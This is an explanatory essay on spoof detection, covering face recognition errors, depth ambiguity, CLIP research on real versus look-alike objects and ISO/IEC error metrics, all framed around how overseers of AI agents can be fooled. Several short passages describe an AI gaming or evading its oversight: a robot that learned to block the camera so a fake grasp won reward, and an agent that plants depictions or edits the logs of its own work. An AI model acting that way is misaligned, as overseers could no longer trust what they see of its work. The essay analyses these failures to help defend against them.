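# Telling depictions from real things: spoof detection and the sensors and overseers of AI systems

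## The problem: a sensor receives a signal, not the thing itself

Spoof detection is the part of computer vision and security engineering that tries to tell a real person or object from a depiction of one. A depiction is anything that represents a thing without being it, such as a photo, a screen image, a mask, a recording, a log entry or a written claim. The object, person or state of affairs it represents is its referent. Most of the work concerns biometrics, the identification of people by face, fingerprint, iris or voice, because a printed photograph or a recorded voice can pass for the person. But any machine that judges the world through a sensor or a record can receive a depiction. Developers of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own rather than only answer questions) depend on cameras, logs and other AI models to judge what their agents have done. The person or AI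 system that makes this judgement is the overseer, and an overseer can mistake a depiction for its referent just as a face scanner can.

A well-documented mistake of this sort happened in Ningbo, in eastern China, on 21 November 2018. Like many Chinese cities, Ningbo used cameras and face recognition to identify jaywalkers and showed their photographs on large street screens. That day a screen showed Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the air-conditioner maker Gree Electric, with a line of text accusing her of having just crossed on a red light. The camera had captured her face from an advertisement on the side of a moving bus, according to Li, in *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* in the South China Morning Post. Dong "wasn't there at all", as Tech in Asia's *Businesswoman in China caught ‘jaywalking’ because her face was on a bus* (2018) put it. The screen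 also gave her government ID and her name, with the surname wrong, Engadget (2018) reported. The police deleted the snapshot and, according to Tang (2018) in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, said they had upgraded the system to avoid a repeat.

The software correctly matched the face on the bus to Dong. The error was concluding from that match that she was there, crossing the road.

### From the world to an action

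Four things happened in sequence at that junction. A bus with a printed panel drove past, which was the state of the world. The camera turned light from the panel into a signal, an array of pixel values. Software turned the signal into a judgement that Dong Mingzhu was crossing on red. The judgement triggered an action, the public display of her name and picture.

*On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) formalizes the same chain. It defines a sensor as a mechanism that maps physical objects onto data, and perception as forming concepts from those data. A system that then acts on its concepts gets "a reality check" from the world. In Ningbo that check came too late to help, because she had already been accused on the screen.

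The link from signal to judgement breaks when a model answers without using what the sensor delivered. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) by replacing the real picture with a blank one. In 28.1% of 9,000 model-question pairs, the model's internal states clearly distinguished the blank image from the real one, but the model still gave a made-up answer. The link from judgement to action breaks when people treat a software match as settled fact. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. In those cases one person was mistaken for another and no depiction was involved, but they show how serious the consequences can be when someone acts on a wrong judgement.

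Depictions enter at the link from world to signal, and there a better model or a more careful police officer may not be enough.

### Why one signal fits many worlds

A camera records how much light arrives from each direction, and many arrangements of matter and light can send it the same pattern. *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading* (Barron and Malik, 2020) illustrates this with a metaphor from the vision scientists Adelson and Pentland, in which a workshop is asked to reproduce an image that looks like a twice-bent sheet with a stroke of dark paint on it. A painter could paint a realistic picture on flat canvas, a sculptor could build an intricate arrangement of bent shapes, and a lighting designer could project light, and all three results would look the same from the camera's position.

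Barron and Malik's mathematics makes the point exact. They write an image as

I = R + S(Z, L)

where I is the logarithm of the image's brightness at each point, Z is the shape of the surface, L is the lighting, S is the shading which that shape has under that lighting, and R is the logarithm of the surface's reflectance, roughly how light or dark its paint is. Pick any shape and any lighting whatever. The equation will still hold, provided the paint makes up the difference: R = I − S(Z, L). Now pick a flat board under even light. The shading is then the same everywhere, so R becomes a copy of the image itself, up to overall brightness. In this model, then, a flat print of the scene is always one of the solutions, for any photograph at all.

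To choose among the solutions, the program looks for the one that maximises P(R)P(Z)P(L), the product of the separate probabilities of the paint, the shape and the lighting. It assumes that surfaces tend to be smooth, that paint tends to be uniform and drawn from a small palette, and that lighting tends to be natural. A detailed print scores badly because its "paint" varies so much. Every candidate reproduces the image perfectly, so the choice depends entirely on these assumptions. They are sensible for an ordinary scene, but they will be less reliable on a street full of advertisements, and may be very unreliable where someone has deliberately made the improbable explanation the true one.

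(Real prints are not perfect solutions. They have edges, a surface texture and a limited range of brightness, and a good deal of spoof detection relies on these flaws.)

Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026) tested this ambiguity in *Less Than Meets the Eye*. They simulated each scene in three versions, with the content physically present, shown on a flat display, or reflected in a mirror, and matched the first views to within a trillionth of a pixel. A classifier that saw only the first view performed at chance in every run. More training data could not have helped, because its inputs were the same whichever answer was right. Moving the camera often distinguished the versions, though for some scenes none of the available movements did.

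Karim and colleagues also ran twelve published depth networks, which estimate how far away things are from a single picture, on real photographs. On 36.9% of frames from a set of mirror scenes, the networks placed the nearest physical surface behind the glass. On a benchmark of printed sheets, posters and monitors, they made larger errors inside the depicted area than outside it in 33.4% of images. The second figure is rough because a network can do worse on one part of an image for many reasons, and Karim and colleagues say that the label does not identify a mechanism.

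Some mistakes about pictures are avoidable, however, because the evidence was there and the model failed to use it or never received it. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) collects 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements that suggest depth on a flat or gently curved surface. In one driving scene, a leading depth model correctly read a painted stretch of road as flat when given the whole image, but reported solid obstacles when given only the painted stretch. Every model tested made errors of this type. The model needed the surroundings to tell that the road was flat, which is a problem for any sensor with a narrow field of view.

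It is less clear how much a second camera helps. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, assembled nearly 3,000 scenes and concluded that various illusions fool one-camera, two-camera and multi-view methods alike. Nguyen and colleagues read the same results more favourably, arguing that ordinary two-camera methods already do very well on pictures and screen replays and that mirrors are harder. If they are right, a flat print is among the easier depictions for a system to catch when it can look from two places. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) found a similar problem in recognition models, which name what an image contains. Models such as CLIP often struggle to tell real objects from look-alikes.

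### How a depiction comes to be in front of the sensor

The Ningbo error was an innocent misreading, since nobody at Gree Electric meant to fool a traffic camera. Another innocent misreading happened in the English city of Bath in 2021. David Knight and his wife, who live in Surrey, were fined for driving in a Bath bus lane on a day when neither of them was in the city. ITV News' *Couple fined for driving in Bath bus lane* (2021) reports that the photographs sent with the fine showed a pedestrian in a T-shirt marked "KNITTER". The Knights' van has the number plate KN19TER. How often errors like these happen depends on how often a confusing image appears by chance. An operator who corrects one can reasonably hope that it stays corrected, because T-shirts and bus advertisements do not change in response to the correction.

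An adversary who uses a depiction to get past a system adapts when the detector improves. Achille and Soatto distinguish two forms of this deception. In spoofing, as they use the word, synthetic data reproduce the measurements that the real thing would have caused. In mimicry, make-up, props or other physical means copy its likeness. They argue that an observer that only receives data must keep adding to its collection of examples and will stay one step behind the attacker. An observer that can influence what the sensor receives, for instance by changing the viewpoint, can in theory get ahead permanently, although no outsider could ever be certain that it had. Their argument assumes idealised learners and concerns what is possible in principle, so it doesn't give a failure rate for any actual system.

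A training process can also produce a depiction by rewarding it. In 2017 OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from human evaluators' feedback. Instead it learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the video. The evaluators approved, and training strengthened the behavior they approved of. No outsider had planted anything, and the robot need not have had any notion of deceiving people. OpenAI dealt with this by adding visual cues to the scene.

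Such rewarded depictions differ from bus advertisements and forged faces because the agent being judged produces them, and the pressure to produce them lasts as long as training does. The sensor being fooled may be a camera, a classifier or a model, and it is a reward sensor when its output serves as the agent's training reward. Training can lead the agent to any gap between what the reward sensor registers and what the developer wanted. A capable agent might also plant a depiction knowingly. It would then be an adversary in the ordinary sense, with an unusually good view of the system it was trying to fool.

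### What a sound judgement has to do

An overseer's judgement should change when the real thing is absent, even if the appearance stays the same. If there is only a picture of a woman at the crossing, the system should not report a woman there, however realistic the picture.

If this requirement is taken literally, a judge that works from the signal alone cannot meet it when the depiction is perfect, because the depiction and the real thing give the judge the same input and therefore produce the same output. So the requirement has to apply to the whole system, including the sensors. The system must either collect another signal that differs between the depiction and the real thing, or decline to answer.

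Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. A person's belief is sensitive if, were it false, they would not hold it. Robert Nozick defended the condition in 1981 as part of an analysis of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes a belief that is true only by luck. James sees a robot dog in a field and takes it for a real one, since nobody could tell the two apart by sight. A real dog happens to be lying a few feet away, out of view, so his belief that there is a dog in the field is true. An overseer could likewise give a long run of correct verdicts if the referent happened to be present each time, and its accuracy would not show what it would do when the referent was missing.

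Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge. It implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that no demon is deceiving him about having them, which they find hard to accept. The objection has some force for engineers too, since no set of sensors responds correctly to every conceivable deception. But an engineer needs only a list of the deceptions worth guarding against, and a rival account of knowledge provides roughly that. On this account, knowing something requires ruling out the relevant alternatives to it. Stine (1976) argued that a visitor to an honest zoo can know that the striped animal is a zebra without checking for a painted mule, because the painted mule is not a relevant alternative there. It would become relevant if the zoo paid its keepers by the number of zebras visitors counted, even though the visitor's eyesight would be no worse.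 Adversaries and training rewards likewise add to the deceptions an overseer must rule out.

A sensor can avoid ever being fooled by rejecting everything. Nozick's analysis of knowledge rules this out by requiring both that the person would not believe the proposition if it were false and that they would believe it if it were true (Dacela, 2017, *where sensitivity don’t work*). A face scanner that violates the second condition locks out its owner. A reward sensor that violates it withholds credit for work the agent did, and so trains the agent away from doing it. Testers of spoof detectors therefore report separate rates for wrongly accepted attacks and wrongly rejected people.

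Karim and colleagues measured some of the effects of abstaining. When they stopped their system from abstaining, it gave confident answers on 76.4% of the simulated scenes that no available camera movement could resolve. With abstention, it gave none on those scenes, and under ideal measurements every answer it did give was right, but it answered only 61.0% of scenes overall. Most of the abstentions were warranted, since the system abstained on just 3.0% of the scenes that a movement could resolve. An alternative rule for choosing the movement answered 43.1% of scenes with the same perfect accuracy, so how often the system abstained depended heavily on how well it chose its camera movement.

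### Why biometric spoof detection is useful evidence

Biometric engineers have long worked on a narrow form of this problem. In a presentation attack, someone shows a biometric sensor an artefact, such as a printed face, or an altered human trait to defeat the system's policy. Presentation attack detection, also called liveness detection or anti-spoofing, is the automatic detection of such attempts. An ordinary, honest use of the sensor is called a bona fide presentation. The trade publication Biometric Update treated the Ningbo error as a reason to doubt the system's liveness detection in *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker*.

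The field has an agreed vocabulary, defined in the first part of a standard published jointly by two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2023). The part on testing sets out methods for measuring and reporting performance and classifies the known types of attack (ISO/IEC, 2023). Researchers can therefore measure how often a given kind of depiction gets through and compare one detector with another. They are testing whether a detector can tell if a live person is in front of the sensor, a question with a definite answer. An AI overseer has to answer vaguer questions, such as whether an agent finished a task properly, and these are unlikely to be easier.

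The standard covers only attacks at the capture device, so it leaves out injection attacks, in which false data enter the system behind the sensor. It was also written for attacks by a person holding something up to a scanner, who gets far fewer tries than an agent that faces the same judge many thousands of times during training.

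## Why recognition models treat pictures as the things pictured

The software in Ningbo had to match a face to a name, which it could do as well with a printed face as with a live one. Most recognition models have a similar task. A model may well label a photograph of a cat, a pencil sketch of a cat and a plush toy cat all as "cat", because its training rewarded that label and did not reward determining whether a cat was present.

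### How a model learns a label

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, that turns the pixels of an image into a score for each label on a fixed list. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If a training image x carries the label y, the model's loss on that image is

loss = −log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the right label. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. Training changes the weights in many small steps that reduce the average loss over the dataset.

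If a dataset has a photograph and a watercolour of a cat, both labelled "cat", the loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to "cat" for each. Distinguishing the watercolour from the photograph would not lower the loss further. If the dataset has only photographs of live cats, the loss doesn't depend on how the model would classify a watercolour, so that classification is a by-product of what the model learned from the photographs.

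According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), the makers of ImageNet, the labelled collection on which a generation of classifiers trained, told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". They tried to exclude drawings rather than include them with the label "not a cat". A classifier trained this way has no label for a picture of a cat, so when it receives one it can only pick the label whose features fit best.

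Those features can be fairly superficial. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, compare the task to finding out whether a sealed box holds water or ice. Nobody needs to open the box, since touching the outside is enough. A model can likewise separate cats from dogs by fur texture, colour and ear shape without any concept of a cat, and a good print reproduces all three. (Peng and colleagues go on to question whether current networks see objects at all. Their evidence is a task in which the network must notice one flipped pixel in the outline of a square hidden in random noise, where accuracy fell to chance as the images grew. People would presumably find that hard too, but the point about fur and ears doesn't depend on it.)

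Image-text models learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One of its networks turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for text. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its own caption closer together and moves mismatched pairs apart. To classify an image, a user writes several candidate descriptions and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's, which measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction.

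Captions carry more information than labels do. Some include words like "oil painting" or "toy", and a model that ignored those words would match images to captions slightly less accurately. But many captions name only the subject, so CLIP's training rewards separating cats from pictures of cats, but probably only weakly.

### Credit for naming the subject of a painting

Robustness researchers, who study whether models keep working on unfamiliar images, have treated naming depictions as a skill to improve. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test set called ImageNet-R (R for "renditions"), which has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes. The researchers collected the images mainly from Flickr, using search words such as "cartoons", "embroidery", "origami", "sculptures", "tattoos" and "toys". A classifier scores a point when it labels an embroidered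 strawberry "strawberry". The researchers kept to 200 classes partly so that any mistake would be glaring. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they point out, annotators would have had to tell renditions of Norwich terriers from those of Norfolk terriers.

Hendrycks and colleagues built the set because human vision copes with abstract renditions, while classifiers often did not. Prior training on Instagram pictures helped classifiers a great deal. The researchers note that artistic renditions are common on Instagram, whereas ImageNet's makers had excluded them.

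Recognising objects across styles is a reasonable goal. Someone searching a photo library for strawberries may want the paintings too, and a model that stops recognising strawberries when the style changes has probably learned something brittle. But ImageNet-R rewards a model for giving the same output for a strawberry and an embroidery of one, while an overseer checking whether there is fruit on a table needs the outputs to differ.

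A model that outputs a single label can't both name what an image shows and indicate whether the thing is actually there. A model with two outputs could, much as people do when they call something a painting of a strawberry. The two goals conflict only if the model learns to ignore the medium by removing information about it from its internal representation, because later stages of processing couldn't recover that information.

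Keeping drawings out of the training data may not prevent the confusion either. Hertzmann argues that people perceive a line drawing roughly as they would a realistic image of the same scene, in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?* (2020). Imagine a smooth object painted matt white and lit only by a lamp at the camera. The brightness at each point of its surface is

I = n · v

where n is the direction in which the surface faces, v is the direction towards the camera, and both have length one. I is 1 where the surface faces the camera squarely and 0 where it turns out of view, so the outline of the object comes out black. Someone who traces the dark curves of that image has made a line drawing. The drawing therefore shares real visual features with a possible view of the object, and a viewer who has never seen a drawing could still recognise it.

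As informal support, Hertzmann ran a depth-estimation program on line drawings. Its developers had trained it only on photographs and live-action video, yet it often produced plausible depths, especially for street scenes. It also often did badly, so the experiment shows only that a model trained on photographs can sometimes work on drawings.

Some individual neurons in CLIP are even less sensitive to the medium. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes a neuron that responds to Spider-Man imagery and to the written word "spider". According to The Decoder, photographs of spiders and drawings also activate it. This is useful for a search engine, but an overseer relying on that neuron alone could not tell a spider from a sign with "spider" written on it.

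One neuron is a small part of the model, though, and CLIP may represent the medium somewhere else. OpenAI's researchers noticed, for example, that CLIP could often recognise a photo taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay in a direction, meaning a pattern spread across many neurons.

### Real cats and look-alike cats in CLIP

The difference between real things and look-alikes lies partly along such a direction. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) collected about 500 images of real things and 700 of look-alikes across 16 categories, including cats, rhinos, spiders, cars and houses. The look-alikes are toys, sculptures, drawings and cases of pareidolia, where a chance pattern resembles something familiar.

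Cohen and colleagues first tested whether CLIP could separate real objects from look-alikes using text descriptions. They used CLIP to compare each image with two descriptions, such as "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat", and took the closer match as the answer. The best pair of descriptions classified 81% of images correctly. Other wordings did much worse, down to 58%, about the score from answering "look-alike" every time.

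They then looked for the difference in the image embeddings themselves. For each category k they computed

d(k) = average embedding of look-alikes − average embedding of real things

and averaged the results over the other 15 categories to classify images in the sixteenth. To judge whether a rhino was real, then, the method used cats, cars and spiders but no rhinos. An image counted as a look-alike if its embedding pointed far enough along this average direction. That rule alone was right 87.8% of the time, and combining the direction with a single text description raised accuracy to about 95%. Both figures are somewhat flattering, because Cohen and colleagues tried several settings and report the best.

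So CLIP had kept a good deal of information about the medium, but ordinary matching of images to descriptions used it poorly. The same correction, a shift along the direction, also improved image search. When Cohen and colleagues searched a large web collection with descriptions of the form "A photo of a cat", human judges accepted 54% of the top five results as real examples without the shift and 86% with it. When the search term was only the object's name, the shift raised the figure from 23% to 78%. Searches for look-alikes usually improved less.

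Shifting an image's embedding along this direction can also change whether a caption describes a depiction or the real thing. Cohen and colleagues fed CLIP's embedding of one spider photograph into a captioning program. The program wrote "Handmade sculpture of a spider" when they shifted the embedding one way and "A close-up of a jumping spider" when they shifted it the other way.

They tested only one small version of CLIP, and most of their look-alikes are easy to tell from the real thing, such as a plush rhino that doesn't have a rhino's skin. The bus advertisement in Ningbo was a photograph of a face with every visible feature in place, and a direction learned from toys and drawings may be of little use for detecting such a photograph.

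### Tests of vision-language models

A tester can ask a vision-language model whether a thing is present, but it is hard to know what the answer depends on. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) studied this in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, using photographs of objects, such as electrical sockets, in which people see a face. They used six models, all small or several years old, including two versions of CLIP. Human annotators had read 3,408 of the faces as animals, cartoons or something else non-human, and three of the models labelled roughly half of these "Human". RetinaFace, a program built to find real faces, reported a face in only about 1% of the images.

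That comparison is a little unfair, because Chen and colleagues had asked the models what kind of face they saw, not whether a person was there. The controls are more informative. For 400 of the images, they also showed the models a piece of background, the face cut into tiles and shuffled, and a patch of the face's average colour. They varied the wording too. The table shows how often one model, LLaVA-1.5, answered "Human".

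| Wording of the five options | Face-like object | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only ("human", "animal" and so on) | 11.0% | 16.8% | 5.8% | 12.0% |
| Described as kinds of face | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| With a hint that a face-like pattern may be present | 96.2% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

The answer clearly depends on the face only in the middle row. Another model, Qwen2-VL, labelled about half of the face-like objects "Human" under that same wording, much like LLaVA-1.5, but it also gave the label to every patch of plain colour. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of these patches, it described a person in all 20, so a test that showed it only real people would have given it a perfect score.

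Asking about appearance and reality separately may help. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) asks a model both how each optical illusion looks and what features it actually has. Some of the figures are fake illusions, which keep the elements that normally mislead the eye but differ from the famous original. Without these, a model could answer correctly by recalling a well-known illusion without examining the figure.

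More recent models still do poorly on a closely related task. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Depth Lies*, collected 1,011 images of 525 scenes containing mirrors, glass, water and other reflective surfaces. They asked ten models whether a given object was visible directly, only as a reflection, or both ways. A model got credit for an object only if it answered three linked questions about it correctly. Guessing would have scored 12.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 37.4%. People scored 85.1% from the ordinary images and 92.3% when they also had the depth readings that the models received.

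Yin and colleagues had marked the reflective areas for the models, so the models had not simply overlooked the mirrors. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.8%, so there has been some progress, and a larger model might do better, since Flash models are Google's lighter ones. These scores can't be applied to prints and screens, because a reflected object exists somewhere nearby, unlike the subject of many pictures. But in both cases the viewer has to judge much the same thing, whether a visible object is really where it appears to be, and the models were far worse at this than people.

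### What sensor data alone can teach

Better models and more data would presumably raise these scores. Achille and Soatto ask how far any learner could improve this way. They define a concept as whatever produces a stream of observations, and its efflux as the set of all observations it could ever produce. A dataset is a finite sample of the efflux. Two concepts are indistinguishable if their effluxes are identical. A learner understands a concept if, after finitely many observations, it settles permanently on a program that correctly separates what is in the efflux from what is not.

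On these definitions, a cat and a printed photograph of a cat are different concepts whose effluxes overlap. A camera might record the same image of either from straight in front, but not from the side. A dataset drawn entirely from the overlap fits both concepts, however large it grows. Labels don't determine which concept the dataset represents because, as Achille and Soatto point out, a set of photographs labelled "kitchen" could equally stand for "indoors", "furniture", "white stuff" or just "images", unless it covers all the ways kitchens vary.

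They illustrate a related difficulty with whole numbers. Suppose the hidden concept is "multiples of six" and the learner sees 6, 12, 18 and so on. These numbers also fit "multiples of three" and "any whole number". A learner that works down a list of candidates and keeps the first one that fits may stay with "any whole number" forever, because no multiple of six will contradict it. A single counterexample, such as 7 marked "no", would rule it out.

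Image datasets include pictures of dogs and cars as counterexamples to "cat", but they lack convincing pictures of cats labeled "no cat here". Cohen and colleagues supplied 480 images of roughly that kind, along with 350 images of real things, and these were enough to reveal a usable difference between depictions and real things. The fix only covers the kinds of depiction in the collection.

Achille and Soatto also make the stronger claim that a feed-forward network, which passes data through its layers once, without loops, can capture only trivial concepts. Their example is the concept "even number". They prove that the region of the number line that such a network labels even must be a finite set of intervals. Beyond some point, the network therefore gives every number the same label, even though even and odd numbers keep alternating.

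The proof applies only when the numbers have no upper limit, but a digital camera can produce only finitely many images. Within a bounded range, a large enough network can approximate almost any rule. Achille and Soatto reply that the possible images are so numerous that treating them as infinite is more realistic. That seems right about what a network can learn from examples, but it is less convincing about what a network could represent. The even-number result is therefore weak evidence that classifiers cannot separate cats from pictures of cats.

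Their more hopeful conclusion, that an observer able to act can get ahead of a deceiver, rests on the claim that for any collection of distinguishable physical objects, some finite series of actions, such as moving or changing the light, will produce data that tell them apart. This follows largely from the definition of "distinguishable". If two objects have different effluxes, then by definition some observation separates them, and a sensor with enough control can make that observation. A traffic camera bolted to a pole has very little control. The argument also assumes that noise averages out over time, and it puts no limit on how long the series of actions might be.

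For sound, Achille and Soatto conclude that acting doesn't help at all. In their model, sounds add together, so if a listening device emits a sound of its own, its microphone receives a sum that a passive microphone could have received from some other source. But the model treats echoes as noise, and bats and sonar operators learn a lot about their surroundings from echoes.

### How people learn what pictures are

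Human infants also start out unsure about pictures. In *Grasping the Nature of Pictures* (1998), the psychologist Judy DeLoache and colleagues gave nine-month-olds realistic photographs of objects. The babies felt and patted the pictured objects, and some tried to pick them off the page, even though infants that age can already tell a picture from a real object when they see both. Babies in the United States and Ivory Coast behaved the same way. By 19 months, children mostly pointed at the pictures instead.

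According to DeLoache and colleagues, the children's understanding of what a picture is had changed through experience. A baby who grabs at a photographed bottle feels only paper. A robot that reaches for a photograph could learn from the same kind of failure, but a classifier trained on a fixed set of images can't, because it never reaches for anything.

Adults don't seem to lose the first reaction. Cohen and colleagues cite brain recordings in which an object that only looks like a face at first produces a response like that to a real one. Within about a quarter of a second, the brain has told the two apart.

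## Kinds of spoof and how resistance to them is measured

To test whether a system can tell people from depictions of people, a developer has to choose which depictions to use and how to count the system's mistakes. Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, noted that hardly anyone had disclosed how fingerprint readers responded to artificial fingers. They made gelatin fingers and tried them on 11 commercial readers. Every reader accepted them, at rates between 68% and 100% for fingers copied with the owner's cooperation.

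The mailing list Information Security News circulated an article with some of the reactions. One security writer pointed out that the ingredients cost about $10. Vance Bjorn, the chief technology officer of the fingerprint company Digital Persona, replied that Matsumoto had documented "a fairly elaborate process which worked in a lab environment". Bjorn had a point, since an acceptance rate doesn't measure how much skill the attack took.

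A buyer could not have predicted the result from ordinary accuracy figures either. These are usually the false accept rate, how often a system accepts a randomly chosen wrong person, and the false reject rate (FRR), how often it turns away the right one. The Android Developers Blog (2018) pointed out that neither rate accounts for someone actively trying to get in. A gelatin copy carries the owner's ridge pattern, so a reader that almost never confuses two people may still accept the copy nearly every time. Google therefore introduced a separate spoof acceptance rate with version 8.1 of Android, its phone operating system.

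### What attackers want and what they present

ISO/IEC sorts attackers by their purpose. A biometric impostor wants the system to recognise them as someone else, either a particular person or anyone with access. A biometric concealer wants the system not to recognise them as anyone in its records, for instance at a border post with a watch list. The same failure to match a face that keeps an impostor out of a phone lets a concealer past a watch-list camera.

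Impostors usually have a harder job than concealers, because their fake must get past any attack detection, pass the system's quality checks and match the right stored record. A concealer's fake doesn't have to match any stored record, but it should still look like a usable sample, because a failed capture may lead to another attempt or bring over staff.

The attack instrument is whatever the attacker presents to the sensor. ISO/IEC (2024) separates artificial instruments, or artefacts, from those that use a human body or human behaviour.

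| Group | What reaches the sensor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Static artefact | An object that does not imitate behaviour | Printed face, mask, artificial finger |
| Dynamic artefact | A recording that does | Video on a tablet, replayed voice |
| Lifeless | A real body part that is no longer alive | Finger of a dead person |
| Altered | A living person's changed trait | Scarring, surgery |
| Non-conformant | A real trait, presented or imitated misleadingly | Voice mimicry, extreme facial expression |
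| Coerced | The right person's trait, used under duress | Forced use of a finger |
| Conformant | The attacker's own trait, unchanged | A stranger hoping for a chance match |

Most human instruments, unlike photographs, masks and recordings, are not depictions. In a coerced presentation, the correct finger is on the reader and its owner is alive, so a system that checks only for the real thing will accept it. ISO/IEC considers coercion the hardest type of attack to detect automatically. Systems could let users enrol a particular finger as a distress signal, but the capture device cannot interpret that signal without the rest of the system.

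The table also shows why liveness detection is strictly only part of PAD, although the terms are often used interchangeably. A perfect liveness detector would reject the printed face and the dead finger but accept a living person whose fingerprints a surgeon had altered.

A presentation attack requires intent, so the bus advertisement in Ningbo was not one, even though the camera captured a printed face just as it would have in an attack. A detector cannot detect intent, as ISO/IEC acknowledges. Testers can apply the definition because they stage the attacks and know which presentations are attacks, but an operator looking at a rejected customer often doesn't know whether the customer was attempting one.

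### Where false data can enter

An attacker can put something false in front of the sensor, feed false data into the path between the sensor and the judge, or tamper with what the system has stored. A fraudster trying to pass a bank's face check, for example, might hold up a photograph, replace the camera's video with a forged one, or change the recorded result from "failed" to "passed".

ISO/IEC's standard covers only the photograph, so a detector's measured success against prints and masks is no evidence about its resistance to injection.

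*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that PAD offers some protection against injection, because a forged video still has to look like a live person to the detector. It does not consider this enough and requires separate technical controls. Android also rates resistance to injection separately from resistance to presentation attacks. Its *Measure biometric unlock security* counts a phone's biometric pipeline as secure only if someone who has taken over the core of the operating system still can't read the raw biometric data or inject synthetic data to influence the decision.

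Stored data can be false from enrolment. In a morphing attack, someone submits a manipulated image that matches two or more people. If the system stores it as the reference for one of them, the others can pass later checks with their own faces, so the sensor has no fake to detect. An AI agent that edits the log of its own work also attacks stored data, so a better camera would not help its overseer notice the edit.

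### Species, and why nobody can sample them properly

ISO/IEC groups attack instruments into species, which are sets of instruments made by the same method but carrying different people's traits. For example, fake fingers made the same way from the same material, each with a different ridge pattern, are one species. Fake fingers made from a different material are another species.

Testers need this grouping because success rates can differ greatly between species. When they measure ordinary accuracy, they recruit a representative sample of users and expect the error rates to stay about the same if they recruit more. No comparable population of fakes exists. ISO/IEC notes that the age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixture of a fake finger can affect a detector, so testers could easily define tens of thousands of species from current materials. A proper statistical analysis would take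 hundreds of thousands of presentations, and even then the results would not apply to new materials.

A test report therefore describes a detector's performance on a list of known attacks. ISO/IEC says the results give no information about the detector's effectiveness against attacks outside that list. That may be slightly too strong, since a detector that fails on ordinary paper prints probably won't do well on much else, but success on paper prints is little evidence that it will detect masks.

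### The two basic error rates

The attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER, is the share of attack presentations of one species that the detector wrongly classifies as bona fide. Suppose a tester presents a species N times. Let Res(i) be 1 if the detector classifies presentation i as an attack and 0 if it classifies it as bona fide. Then

APCER = 1 − [Res(1) + Res(2) + … + Res(N)] / N

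The bona fide presentation classification error rate, or BPCER, is the share of honest presentations that the detector wrongly classifies as attacks. With M honest presentations and the same meaning of Res,

BPCER = [Res(1) + Res(2) + … + Res(M)] / M

If a detector misses 10 of 200 printed faces, its APCER for that species is 5%. If it flags 12 of 1,000 real users as spoofs, its BPCER is 1.2%.

The tester calculates an APCER for every species. For an overall security figure, ISO/IEC recommends taking the highest of them rather than the average:

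overall APCER = max(APCER of species 1, APCER of species 2, …)

ISO/IEC illustrates the choice between average and worst-case error rates with two imaginary systems and ten species, each presented 100 times. System 1 catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% of attacks overall. System 2 catches 85% of attacks from each species. System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species can defeat it every time. Its worst-case APCER is 100%, against 15% for System 2.

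It is also easy to raise an average without improving the detector. If the tester added ten more species that System 1 always catches, System 1's average would rise to 95%, but it would still miss the same spoofs as before.

The worst case isn't always the right figure, though. ISO/IEC adds that System 1 would be the better choice if the operator could somehow keep attackers from using the tenth species. Attackers who know little and choose their instruments at random or by how easy they are to make would also succeed at less than the maximum rate.

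There is also a statistical drawback. Suppose ten species each have a true APCER of 5% and the tester presents each one only 20 times. By chance alone, the worst species will usually show a rate of 10% or 15%. So a laboratory that tries many species a few times each can make a detector look worse than it is, while one that tries only a few easy species will make it look better. ISO/IEC warns that laboratories may not reproduce each other's rates, and that a tester with more skill or better materials may get a higher APCER from the same species.

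### Trading one error for the other

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets a threshold. Suppose a higher score means a more suspicious presentation and the system rejects everything at or above the threshold. Raising the threshold rejects fewer honest users but lets in more attacks, so APCER goes up as BPCER goes down. Lowering it has the opposite effect. A vendor can get almost any APCER by moving the threshold, so an APCER quoted without a BPCER is close to meaningless.

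ISO/IEC requires evaluators to report both rates and does not let them average the two. They may fix one rate and state the other. "BPCER20", for example, is the BPCER at the threshold where APCER is 5%, or one in 20. Evaluators may also plot BPCER against APCER across all thresholds, so buyers can compare two detectors at their preferred balance of errors.

A sensor sometimes does not react to a presentation at all, and the rates also depend on whether the evaluator counts that as a successful defence. Say a tester presents a fake 100 times, the sensor does not react 50 times and the system accepts the fake five times. The attack success rate is 5% if the non-responses count and 10% if they don't. ISO/IEC asks evaluators to define a non-response and report how often it happens. Android leaves out attempts in which the phone could not collect enough data to try a match.

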